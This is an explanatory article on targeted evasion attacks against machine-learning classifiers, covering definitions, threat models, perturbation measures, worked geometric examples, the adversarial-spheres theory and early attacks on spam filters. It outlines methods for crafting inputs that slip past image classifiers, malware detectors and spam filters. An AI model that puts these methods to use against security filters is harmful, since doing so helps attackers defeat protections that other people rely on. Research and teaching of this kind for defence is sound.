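# Targeted evasion attacks: inputs that a classifier assigns to a class chosen by the attacker

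## What a targeted evasion attack is

A targeted evasion attack makes a trained machine-learning model assign an input to a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker doesn't change the model, only the input it is given to classify, such as a photograph, a recording or a computer file. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, give the example of someone who draws on a stop sign with a marker until a self-driving car classifies it as a "no parking" sign. A person would still recognize it as a stop sign.

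The word "evasion" distinguishes the attack from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment. "Targeted" means that only the chosen label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Researchers usually call the altered inputs adversarial examples, a looser term. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined it, noted that it has no standard definition and that its usage has changed. He preferred to apply it to any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", a definition that requires neither a chosen label nor a limit on the size of the change.

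Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. About a decade later, Christian Szegedy and his co-authors discovered, partly by accident, that deep networks have the same weakness. They wanted to see what image-recognition networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected visible changes to the object or its background but found changes that people could hardly see.

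Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Posing as a particular person is a targeted goal, whatever the method. The taxonomy also describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images, without optimisation.

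### Two ways to divide the same space

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers called features, and returns one of K labels. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) attacked the vision system of a humanoid robot. The system's inputs were images of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, so each image was a point in a space of 49,152 dimensions. Its classifier, like most, computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, one for each label. The surfaces where the label changes form the learned boundary.

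A second function, h, gives every input its correct label. It divides the same space along the true boundary, which f's boundary is unlikely to match exactly for any nontrivial task. The inputs on which f and h differ make up the region of disagreement.

Take an input x of source class s, so that h(x) = s, and a target class t other than s. Fix a budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The attack is a search for an input x′ that meets three conditions:

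size of (x′ − x) ≤ ε,  f(x′) = t,  h(x′) = s.

The condition on h ensures that the outcome is an error. Without it, replacing the stop sign with a real "no parking" sign would count as a successful attack, even though a model that reported "no parking" would be right.

The input x′ must lie where the true region of s overlaps the learned region of t. Each ordered pair of different classes has its own overlap, so K classes have K(K − 1) overlaps, which is 90 for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. With only two classes, the source determines the target, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Some overlaps may be empty, and others may be too far from a given x to reach within the budget. Burkard and Lagesse expect similar classes to be easier to confuse, so a horse may need a smaller change to be classified as a camel than as a lizard.

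Burkard and Lagesse also illustrate this with a diagram whose two axes each stand for one feature of the data. A solid line marks the true boundary between classes A and B, and dashed lines mark the boundary that the model has learned. The adversarial input sits in a gap between the two, on the B side of the true boundary and the A side of the learned one, so B is the source class and A is the target. If training could bring the boundaries closer together, the attacker would have a smaller gap in which to find such inputs.

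The picture is helpful, but it assumes a lot. Nobody can draw the solid line for photographs of animals or road signs, because nobody knows h. Burkard and Lagesse acknowledge this and note that an expert human analyst normally takes the place of h, which raises doubts of its own. The picture also gives every point exactly one true class. Their counterexample is an image halfway between an apple and an orange. A tiny change can move the model to either answer, and neither is wrong in any useful sense. Finally, the picture has only two features. With thousands of features, a point has thousands of independent directions in which it might cross a boundary, and a flat drawing cannot show how near the closest crossing is.

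Burkard and Lagesse argue that the gap survives training because crafted inputs come from parts of the input space that the training data rarely or never reach, and that a held-out test set drawn from the same source does not reach either. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain this statistically in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning. Test accuracy estimates the average error over naturally occurring inputs, so a model could score 100% and still be wrong about a great many inputs that have practically no chance of occurring naturally. An attacker can search for those inputs rather than drawing inputs at random.

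The region of disagreement is more than the thin sliver along a badly fitted line that the two-line drawing shows. In the robot that Melis and colleagues studied, a deep network turns the image into 4,096 intermediate numbers, and a simpler classifier then labels those. Some adversarial inputs land in "blind spots", regions of this intermediate space that are far from all training data but that the classifier still assigns to some class, possibly with high confidence. A rule that rejects anything far from known examples can catch these. Larger perturbations were worse because they produced inputs whose intermediate numbers lay among the training examples of the target class, although the images still looked nothing like objects of that class. No adjustment to the final classifier can separate such inputs from genuine ones, so the repair has to start with the deep network.

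### What the attacker wants

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) distinguished four goals an attacker might have when supplying inputs to a trained classifier.

| Goal | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The model becomes less sure of its answer; the label need not change |
| Misclassification | The model gives any label other than the original one |
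| Targeted misclassification | The model gives label t to some input, which the attacker may build in any way |
| Source/target misclassification | The model gives label t to a particular input that belongs to class s |

The definition above corresponds to source/target misclassification. Targeted misclassification does not require a source class, so it also covers images that look like noise to people. Every source/target misclassification is also a plain misclassification, but the reverse is not true when the model assigns a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose.

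Confidence reduction differs from the other goals because the model's answer may stay correct. It matters because the system around the model may act on the model's confidence. In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues mention intrusion detectors that raise an alarm only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. An attacker who lowers the confidence far enough avoids the alarm without changing any label.

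In computer security terms, all four are attacks on integrity, meaning that they corrupt the system's output. Attacks on availability keep legitimate users from getting useful service, and attacks on privacy or confidentiality extract information about the model or its training data. Integrity and availability attacks can overlap. Biggio and Roli's table of attacks, organized by goal and by what the attacker can alter, has no entry for availability attacks that work through test inputs alone, but the 2016 survey has an example that would fit there. If altered images make a self-driving car stop suddenly on a motorway, the model has made an ordinary classification error, as in an integrity attack, but the consequence is that traffic behind the car can't use the road.

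NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies evasion as an integrity violation that occurs at deployment, after training. For attacks that query a trained model, it lists inputs designed to use up energy and time under availability violations. The taxonomy is slightly inconsistent about whether the attacker must choose the class. It introduces evasion as changing a classification to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", which describes a targeted attack, but a page later it says evasion attacks can be targeted or untargeted.

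The 2025 edition is the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a public draft of its successor on 9 November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, AI systems that take actions as well as give answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) still lists evasion among the draft's keywords.

### A word with two meanings

"Targeted" has different meanings in different papers. In an older convention from security research, it describes the choice of victim. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific set of samples misclassified, perhaps those of one user, while in an indiscriminate attack any sample will do. Biggio and Roli keep that convention. To describe the choice of label, they call an attack "error-specific" when the attacker wants one particular wrong class and "error-generic" when any wrong class will do. A footnote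 explains that they don't call error-specific attacks "targeted" because it would cause confusion.

| Source | One chosen wrong label | Any wrong label | Chosen victims or samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli; Melis and colleagues | error-specific | error-generic | targeted |
| Burkard and Lagesse | targeted | indiscriminate | no separate term |
| Vassilev and colleagues | targeted (of evasion) | untargeted | targeted (of poisoning) |

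"Indiscriminate" is ambiguous in the same way, since Burkard and Lagesse apply it to labels and Biggio and Roli apply it to victims. NIST's taxonomy uses "targeted" in both senses. Its glossary defines a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples, while its section on evasion uses the word for attacks that aim for a chosen class.

The two choices are independent. Melis and colleagues describe a known terrorist who wants to evade video surveillance and does not care which identity the system reports. This attack is error-generic, but the older convention could well call it targeted because only one person's face matters. Their example of an error-specific attack is someone who wants to pass for a specific user. From here on, "targeted" means that the attacker chooses the label.

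### Measuring the change

Most studies measure a perturbation in one of three ways. Its L0 size is the number of features that changed. Its L2 size is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L-infinity size is the largest change to any single feature. A perturbation that adds 3 to one feature, subtracts 4 from another and leaves the rest alone has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 5 and an L-infinity size of 4.

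These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), with brightness from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel fully white has size 1 by every measure. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 has an L0 size of 784 and an L2 size of 2.8, but an L-infinity size of only 0.1. An attack that keeps its L0 size small tends to leave a few conspicuous specks, while one that keeps its L-infinity size small spreads a faint change over the whole picture. None of the three measures determines which change a person would notice first, because that depends on the image.

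Nobody can evaluate h by formula, so researchers commonly also use the budget to keep the perturbation small and assume that the true class has not changed. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, where a tiny change to each pixel seldom turns a dog into a cat, but the size of a change is an imperfect guide to whether the true class has changed. A small change can alter the true class of a borderline input, and a large one, such as a new background behind a stop sign, can leave the true class unchanged.

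The setting also limits how an attacker can change an image. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. Melis and colleagues point out that an attacker can also confine the change to one patch, which could then become a sticker on the real object. Burkard and Lagesse consider the risk that a passenger in the car will notice too much ink on a stop sign and brake manually.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the budget, so a rate quoted without one is not very informative. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a model's accuracy as the budget increases. Comparing these curves for two models can show that the one with higher accuracy on clean data has a sharp drop in accuracy at a smaller budget.

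### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute how each feature of the input affects each score. In a black-box attack the attacker can at most send inputs and look at what comes back. Papernot and colleagues drew finer distinctions in 2015, with five levels of knowledge:

- the training data together with the full network
- the network's architecture and parameters, without the training data
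- a surrogate set of data resembling the training data, without the network
- an "oracle", meaning the ability to submit inputs of one's own and see the outputs
- a collection of input–output pairs that the attacker had no part in choosing

They compared the last two with chosen-plaintext and known-plaintext attacks in cryptography. Their own method needed only the architecture and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" only for an attacker who also has the training data, and call anything between that and "black-box" "gray-box".

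The NIST taxonomy defends the white-box assumption mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case, but the assumption is sometimes realistic. Companies ship compressed models inside smartphones, as the 2016 survey notes, and a determined phone owner may be able to recover the parameters.

Black-box attackers have two main methods. One is to query the real model many times and infer from its answers how to change the input. This is easier if the model returns scores than if it returns only a label, but recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The other is to run a white-box attack on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and then try the resulting input on the real model in the hope that it transfers.

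Biggio and Roli argue that attackers never have zero knowledge of the classifier. Someone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its training data are pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. Someone who attacks a malware detector has to know at least whether it analyzes a program's code or its behavior when run, because changes to something the detector doesn't analyze would have no effect on its output.

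### An example with three classes

Given enough knowledge to compute or estimate the scores, the attacker still has to decide what to optimise. Papernot and colleagues posed the problem as finding the smallest perturbation δ for which the model's output on x + δ is the desired one. Melis and colleagues instead fixed the budget and looked for the input within it that maximises

(score of t) − (highest score among all other classes).

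The model outputs t when this margin is positive. Their algorithm computes the direction in which the margin rises fastest, takes a step that way, moves the result back within the budget if it falls outside, and repeats until the margin stops improving. Biggio and Roli favour this version for security testing because the smallest successful perturbation only reaches the edge of the target region. An attacker whose budget allows a larger change would prefer to go further into the region, where the model gives the wrong answer with more confidence.

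Melis and colleagues illustrated the choice of label with a drawing of three classes, in which a circle around a blue starting point shows how far the attacker may move it. In the untargeted attack, the attacker moves the point into the red region, which is nearest. In the targeted attack, the attacker must move it toward the green region, even though it would be easier to cause an error by moving it into the red one.

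A numerical example shows how the size of the change an attack must make to an input can differ. Suppose each class has a linear score, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weights w_A, w_B and w_C. An input x, which truly belongs to A, scores 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The weight differences w_B − w_A and w_C − w_A both have length 2.

A perturbation δ changes B's score relative to A's by the dot product of w_B − w_A with δ. This change is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, here 2 × |δ|, and it reaches that maximum when δ points along w_B − w_A. B's score starts 1 point below A's, so the boundary between them is 1/2 = 0.5 away. C starts 3 points below A, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can close at most 1 point of that gap, so C stays below A. A perturbation along w_B − w_A slightly longer than 0.5 therefore makes the model classify the input as B, which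 completes the untargeted attack.

For C the same calculation gives 3/2 = 1.5, the distance at which C can tie with A. This is only a lower bound, because C must also beat B to become the model's answer, and the move that raises C's score may also raise B's. How much B's score changes depends on the angle between the two weight differences.

| Angle between w_B − w_A and w_C − w_A | Scores after moving 1.5 straight towards C | Distance to C's region |
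|---|---|---|
| 90° | C level with A, B behind by 1 | 1.5 |
| 60° | C level with A, B ahead by 0.5 | about 1.53 |
| 30° | C level with A, B ahead by about 1.6 | about 2.19 |
| 0° | C level with A, B ahead by 2 | no such region |

At 60° the nearest point of C's region is the corner where all three scores tie. To reach it, the attacker moves 0.5 in B's direction, which closes B's gap with A, and about 1.44 at right angles to that, for a total distance of √(0.5² + 1.44²) ≈ 1.53. At 0° B and C have identical weights, so B leads C by 2 points at every input and no perturbation can produce the label C.

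For any classifier, linear or not, and under any of the three measures of size, the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. Every input that the model labels C is also an input that it labels something other than A, so the nearest input labeled C cannot be closer than the nearest input with any wrong label. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the same size as the smallest one across the K − 1 possible targets. Targeting C therefore requires a larger perturbation unless C is the nearest wrong label.

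A distance of 1.5 may be very small. Suppose x is the 784-pixel image from before, the weight difference between C and A is spread evenly over all pixels, and no pixel reaches the limit of black or white. Then changing each pixel by about 0.054 in the right direction closes the whole gap of 3 points, even though each pixel contributes less than 0.004 points. Burkard and Lagesse called this kind of accumulation the linearity hypothesis and described it as the most accepted explanation of why adversarial examples exist. According to this hypothesis, small changes add up because deep networks consist largely of linear parts and behave roughly linearly over short distances.

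This arithmetic doesn't involve h, so it locates the learned region of C but not the true regions the attacker crosses to reach it. If the true region of A ended 1.2 away in that direction and the true region of C began there, an input moved by 1.6 would really be a C, and the model would be correct to label it C. The attack exists only if the learned region of C extends into the true region of A, and checking that requires knowing where the true boundary is.

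## Two problems whose true boundary is known exactly

In some artificial problems, a formula gives the true class of every input, so anyone can check whether an attack really caused an error. Two well-studied examples are computing logical AND with a two-input network and classifying points by which of two spheres in 500 dimensions they lie on. Both problems have only two classes, so any untargeted attack is also a targeted one.

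### A network trained on AND

Logical AND returns 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the 2015 paper that distinguished the four attacker goals, Papernot and colleagues extended the rule to all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 by rounding each number first. The true answer is 1 for (0.8, 0.6) and 0 for (0.7, 0.3). When the first input is 1, the true boundary is where the second input equals 0.5.

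The network had two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron computed a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and applied the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to get a value between 0 and 1. Papernot and colleagues trained the network for 100 passes over 1,000 samples of the four cases of AND, and rounded its output to get a label.

At (1, 0.37) the output was 0.11, which rounds to 0, the correct answer. At (1, 0.43) the output was 0.95, which rounds to 1, but the correct answer was still 0 because 0.43 also rounds to 0. An attacker who wanted the label 1 could get it by adding 0.06 to the second input.

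The output passes 0.5 between these two points, so the learned boundary crosses the edge near 0.4. The region of disagreement along this edge runs from there to the true boundary at 0.5, and inputs in it have source class 0 and target class 1. An input past this region, at 0.55 for example, is not a successful attack because its true class is 1.

With two inputs, an attacker could find the strip by trial and error. Papernot and colleagues wanted a method that would also work with hundreds of inputs, so they used the derivative of the output F with respect to each input. For the second input, x₂, the chain rule gives

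∂F/∂x₂ = F(1 − F) × (a term that depends on the weights and the hidden neurons).

The factor F(1 − F) is largest on the learned boundary, where F = 0.5 and the factor is 0.25. It is about 0.10 at the first of the two points and 0.05 at the second, and it approaches zero as the output nears 0 or 1. A plot of the derivative over the square therefore has a sharp ridge along the learned boundary and is nearly flat on either side. Between the two points the slope averages 0.84/0.06 = 14, so adding 0.01 to x₂ adds about 0.14 to the output. Near (1, 0) the slope is close to zero and small changes barely affect the output, which is why Papernot and colleagues advised attackers to search elsewhere. They used the same derivative, computed for 784 pixels, in their attack on handwritten digits.

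The ridge marks only where the learned boundary lies, so we need the rounding rule to show that the answer at (1, 0.43) is wrong.

The training data may explain the gap. If the 1,000 samples were copies of the four corners of the square, as the description suggests, a boundary that crossed the edge at 0.1 or 0.9 would have fitted them just as well. Any of these networks would have scored 100% on a test set of more such copies.

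### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Training points from the whole square would probably have improved the AND network. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem with unlimited training data drawn from the same distribution as the test data.

Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, both centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The two spheres are equally likely, and the task is to tell which one the point is on. The point's distance from the origin always gives the correct answer.

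Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, so its true error rate is very likely below 1.5 in 10 million.

Next they attacked it by starting from a random point and taking small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the measure of error used in training. After each step they rescaled the point to its original distance from the origin, which kept it on its own sphere and so in the same true class. From points on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18. The outer sphere is 0.3 away, so these errors were on average closer than any member of the other class. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

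The errors were hard to see in a random two-dimensional slice through the space, where the learned boundary was nearly a perfect circle between the two spheres. But in a slice chosen to contain two directions the attack had found, the network misclassified the whole circle where the slice cut the outer sphere.

In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, although it may have missed some. With 100 dimensions, the average distance settled at about 0.7.

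A simpler model shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors so close. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a "quadratic network", whose learned boundary is always an ellipsoid. After a rotation of the input, it labels a point z as "inner" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

The model is perfect only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range.

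To see why so many wrong coefficients cause so few errors on random points, suppose that half of the 500 coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so that all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.8 and the label is correct. The label becomes wrong only if the group with coefficient 1.2 has at least three-quarters of the squared length, which happens for fewer than one random point in 10¹⁶. An attacker can reach that share by moving a typical point a distance of only 0.26.

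### How error rate limits distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors must be close for any model that makes enough of them. Let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and let d be the average straight-line distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point. If μ is above 0 and no more than one half, then d is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

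where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time.

The proof uses a theorem from 1977, which shows that errors covering a given share of the sphere are farthest from the average point when they form a cap. A cap consists of all the points above a certain height near one pole. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, and in high dimensions it is close to normally distributed. A cap that covers 1% of a sphere in 500 dimensions therefore starts at a height of 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. Most of the sphere's area is near the equator, so the average point is only about 0.10 from the cap, and no model with 99% accuracy can keep its errors farther away than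 that.

| Fraction misclassified | Greatest average distance, 500 dimensions | Greatest average distance, 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.191 | 0.019 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.023 |

These figures come from the approximate formula. Making 100,000 times fewer errors only a little more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the maximum the theorem allows.

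The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere and that the model makes some errors, so it does not apply to a perfect model. Perfect models exist for this problem. The quadratic network became one when it had unlimited training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution, based on distances between points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart, so a suitable distance cutoff links a new point to the training points of the inner sphere if it belongs there, and leaves it isolated if it belongs to the outer one. Small changes to the point do not change the result.

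### Why a test score doesn't show how close the errors are

The theorem limits how far away errors can be at a given error rate, but there is no limit on how close they can be. Suppose a model misclassified only a very thin band around the equator of the inner sphere. The band's area could be too small for any test to detect, yet in 500 dimensions the average point would be only about 0.04 away from it. Adding more bands, each thinner, would bring the errors even closer.

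A test score gives almost no weight to unlikely inputs, but errors can be unlikely for different reasons. In the AND problem, a test on the corners would never include a point such as (1, 0.43). On the spheres, every point is equally likely, and a test misses the errors only because together they cover so little area. Defences that look for inputs unlike the training data might therefore help with the AND network but would not help with the spheres.

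Handwritten digits are closer to the AND problem. Burkard and Lagesse note that the 4s held back for testing have the same angular shape and long straight lines as the 4s used in training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front, because they fail on improbable inputs.

Training can also miss worst-case errors, since it usually minimises an average loss. Gilmer and colleagues set a quadratic network's coefficients so that it made no errors, then trained it further. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

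### More inputs and smaller changes

The number of inputs also matters for a simpler reason. Suppose that a classifier's scores are weighted sums, that the target class is 3 points behind the source class, and that the weights of the two classes differ by 0.02 at every input. The attacker changes each input by δ, up or down depending on the sign of the difference. Each change gains 0.02δ, so n of them gain 0.02δn, and the attacker needs

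δ = 3/(0.02n) = 150/n.

For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and δ is about 0.19 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is a visible change. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and δ is about 0.001, a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. To store the attack in such a file, the attacker could change only about 38,000 of the inputs, each by one full step.

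This comparison keeps the weight differences at 0.02 as the image grows. If the Euclidean length of the vector of differences stayed the same instead, each difference would shrink, and an attack on the larger image would have to change each input by about 0.014. The advantage of more inputs would be smaller but still considerable.

The linearity hypothesis mentioned earlier generalizes this argument. If the weights have average size m, changing each of n inputs by ε can shift a score by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2014. They argued that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too linear, since designers had chosen almost linear components to make training easier. Other researchers had previously suggested that the cause was extreme non-linearity.

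The idea led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes only one step. It computes whether raising each input value would increase or decrease the loss, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised a linear classifier's error rate at distinguishing 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is a quarter of the brightness range, which is a large change, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that people can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

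They also found that when a deep network and a linear one both misclassified an altered digit, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This fits the idea that both had learned similar weights. The agreement matters for targeted attacks because the attacker needs a particular wrong label to carry over from one model to another.

The linear explanation was influential, but later evidence counts against its strict form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks made of exactly linear pieces, and reports that an image and its altered version lay on different pieces and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the assumption that the network is exactly linear around each image. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that small effects accumulate, since the network's output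 can still change steadily along a path that crosses many pieces. The quadratic network is also a problem for the linear explanation, because it has nearby errors even though its boundary is curved by design. Other researchers have since looked for explanations in the features that networks learn or in the shape of the data.

### Are natural images like the spheres?

The most serious objection to the sphere result is that photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7% of the images, and its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3. So an error rate of about 1% does not force errors to be close on MNIST, and the ordinary network's errors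 were much closer than they had to be. Another team used adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Their network had roughly twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0. On the spheres, by contrast, a model can increase the distance substantially only by making fewer errors.

People may also be a counterexample. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people make some errors but seem hard to fool with small changes. This evidence is limited because nobody can compute the derivatives of a person's judgement and use them to search for the worst change.

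Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results that hold for every classifier, even a perfect one. Suppose a class is spread evenly over the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, and the classifier assigns that class to no more than half of the sphere. Then at least 95% of the points in the class are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point the classifier assigns to another class. The guarantee weakens as the class becomes more concentrated, and at a distance of 0.1 it disappears if the class is anywhere 20 times as dense as an even spread.

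The result applies to perfect classifiers only because Shafahi and colleagues count any perturbed input whose label changes as an adversarial example. If the classifier is perfect, the new label is correct, and the attacker has moved the input across the true boundary. Such an input is not a successful evasion attack by the definition used here.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that the number of dimensions alone does not determine how easily a classifier can be fooled. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as hard to fool on the enlarged images as on the originals, once the attacker's budget grows in proportion to the image. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the enlarged images, which the researchers attributed to weak training.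 Enlarged digits and images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, both had about 3,100 dimensions, but attackers could fool the photograph classifiers with far smaller changes. The researchers concluded that the variety of the images mattered more than the number of pixels.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses similar geometry to extend these results to networks with random weights, so adversarial examples can exist without training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a more encouraging result for models that need to resist most, but not all, perturbations within a budget. In the problem it analyses, the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In high dimensions, the worst perturbation is more dangerous but very unlikely to be found by chance.

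Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the theory on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. They estimated that each class occupies an extremely small volume, which shrinks further at higher resolutions. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for classes this concentrated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere result alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

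The attacks still became easier as resolution rose when measured by the change per pixel, but not when measured by the total change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks on versions of the same images from 64 to 400 pixels a side. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed for 90% success fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated images. But the largest images had 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the total Euclidean length of the change grew by factors of about 2.6 and 1.3.

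The same researchers studied how much farther an attacker must move an input to get a chosen label instead of any wrong one. Their theorem assumes that inputs are spread throughout a cube and that every label covers at least a fixed fraction V of it. The distance that guarantees success is then about √(ln(1/V)/π) longer for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one. If each label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, this difference is about 1.5 in any number of dimensions, whereas the diagonal of the cube is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real networks may not satisfy the assumption. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave random noise to a digit classifier, it confidently labelled almost all of it as digits, but 45.3% of these mistakes were 5s and none were 8s.

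In the experiments, targeted attacks on the smallest images needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, which is slightly less than twice the distance. For images 400 pixels a side, the ratio fell to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical noise in the results for AI-generated pictures because the changes to those pictures were so small.

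Another account attributes targeted attacks to the size of the learned regions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated many images by altering random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen CIFAR-10 class with more than 90% confidence. They found that these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. They argue that if a class's region extends in nearly every direction, every image must be close to it, whichever class the attacker chooses. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most resistant network's regions had about 250.

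The method may exaggerate the link between dimension and distance. Random noise varies in nearly every direction, so if a small change reaches the target region, the altered images will vary in nearly every direction too. A short distance would then produce a high measured dimension, rather than the other way round. The correlation with resistance to attack is informative, but it does not show that reducing the dimension of these regions would make a network harder to attack.

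## A malicious file made to pass as harmless

Spam filters and malware detectors sort inputs into two classes, harmful and harmless, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, as they were in the AND and sphere problems. But here only one of the two possible errors helps the attacker. A spammer profits when a filter delivers an advertisement, but not when it blocks a letter from somebody's bank. The source class is therefore always "harmful" and the target class "harmless".

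The defender also has one error to fear more than the other, because losing a real letter is usually much worse than receiving one more advertisement. Defenders therefore set the threshold so that the filter seldom blocks legitimate mail. This shrinks the part of the region of disagreement where the filter labels harmless inputs "harmful", but it enlarges the part where the filter labels harmful inputs "harmless", which is the part the attacker needs.

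### Early attacks on spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) described spam filtering as a game with payoffs for both sides. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and, in the simplest version, lost 1 point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a weight for each word based on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The spammer's best strategy was to start by adding the words whose weights most favored a "legitimate" classification.

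In a test on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that considered whether each message could be a disguised version of some spam message, and it missed only 93. This result depends on generous assumptions, since the filter knew how hard each change to a message was for the spammer, and the spammer did not expect the filter to adapt. When both sides kept adapting for several rounds, they never settled on stable strategies. Words that spammers overused stopped looking legitimate, so spammers dropped them, and then the words looked legitimate again.

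The spammer in this game also knew the filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The algorithm starts from a legitimate message and changes it step by step towards the spam that the spammer wants to send. Each step removes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, and the change is kept if the filter still accepts the result.

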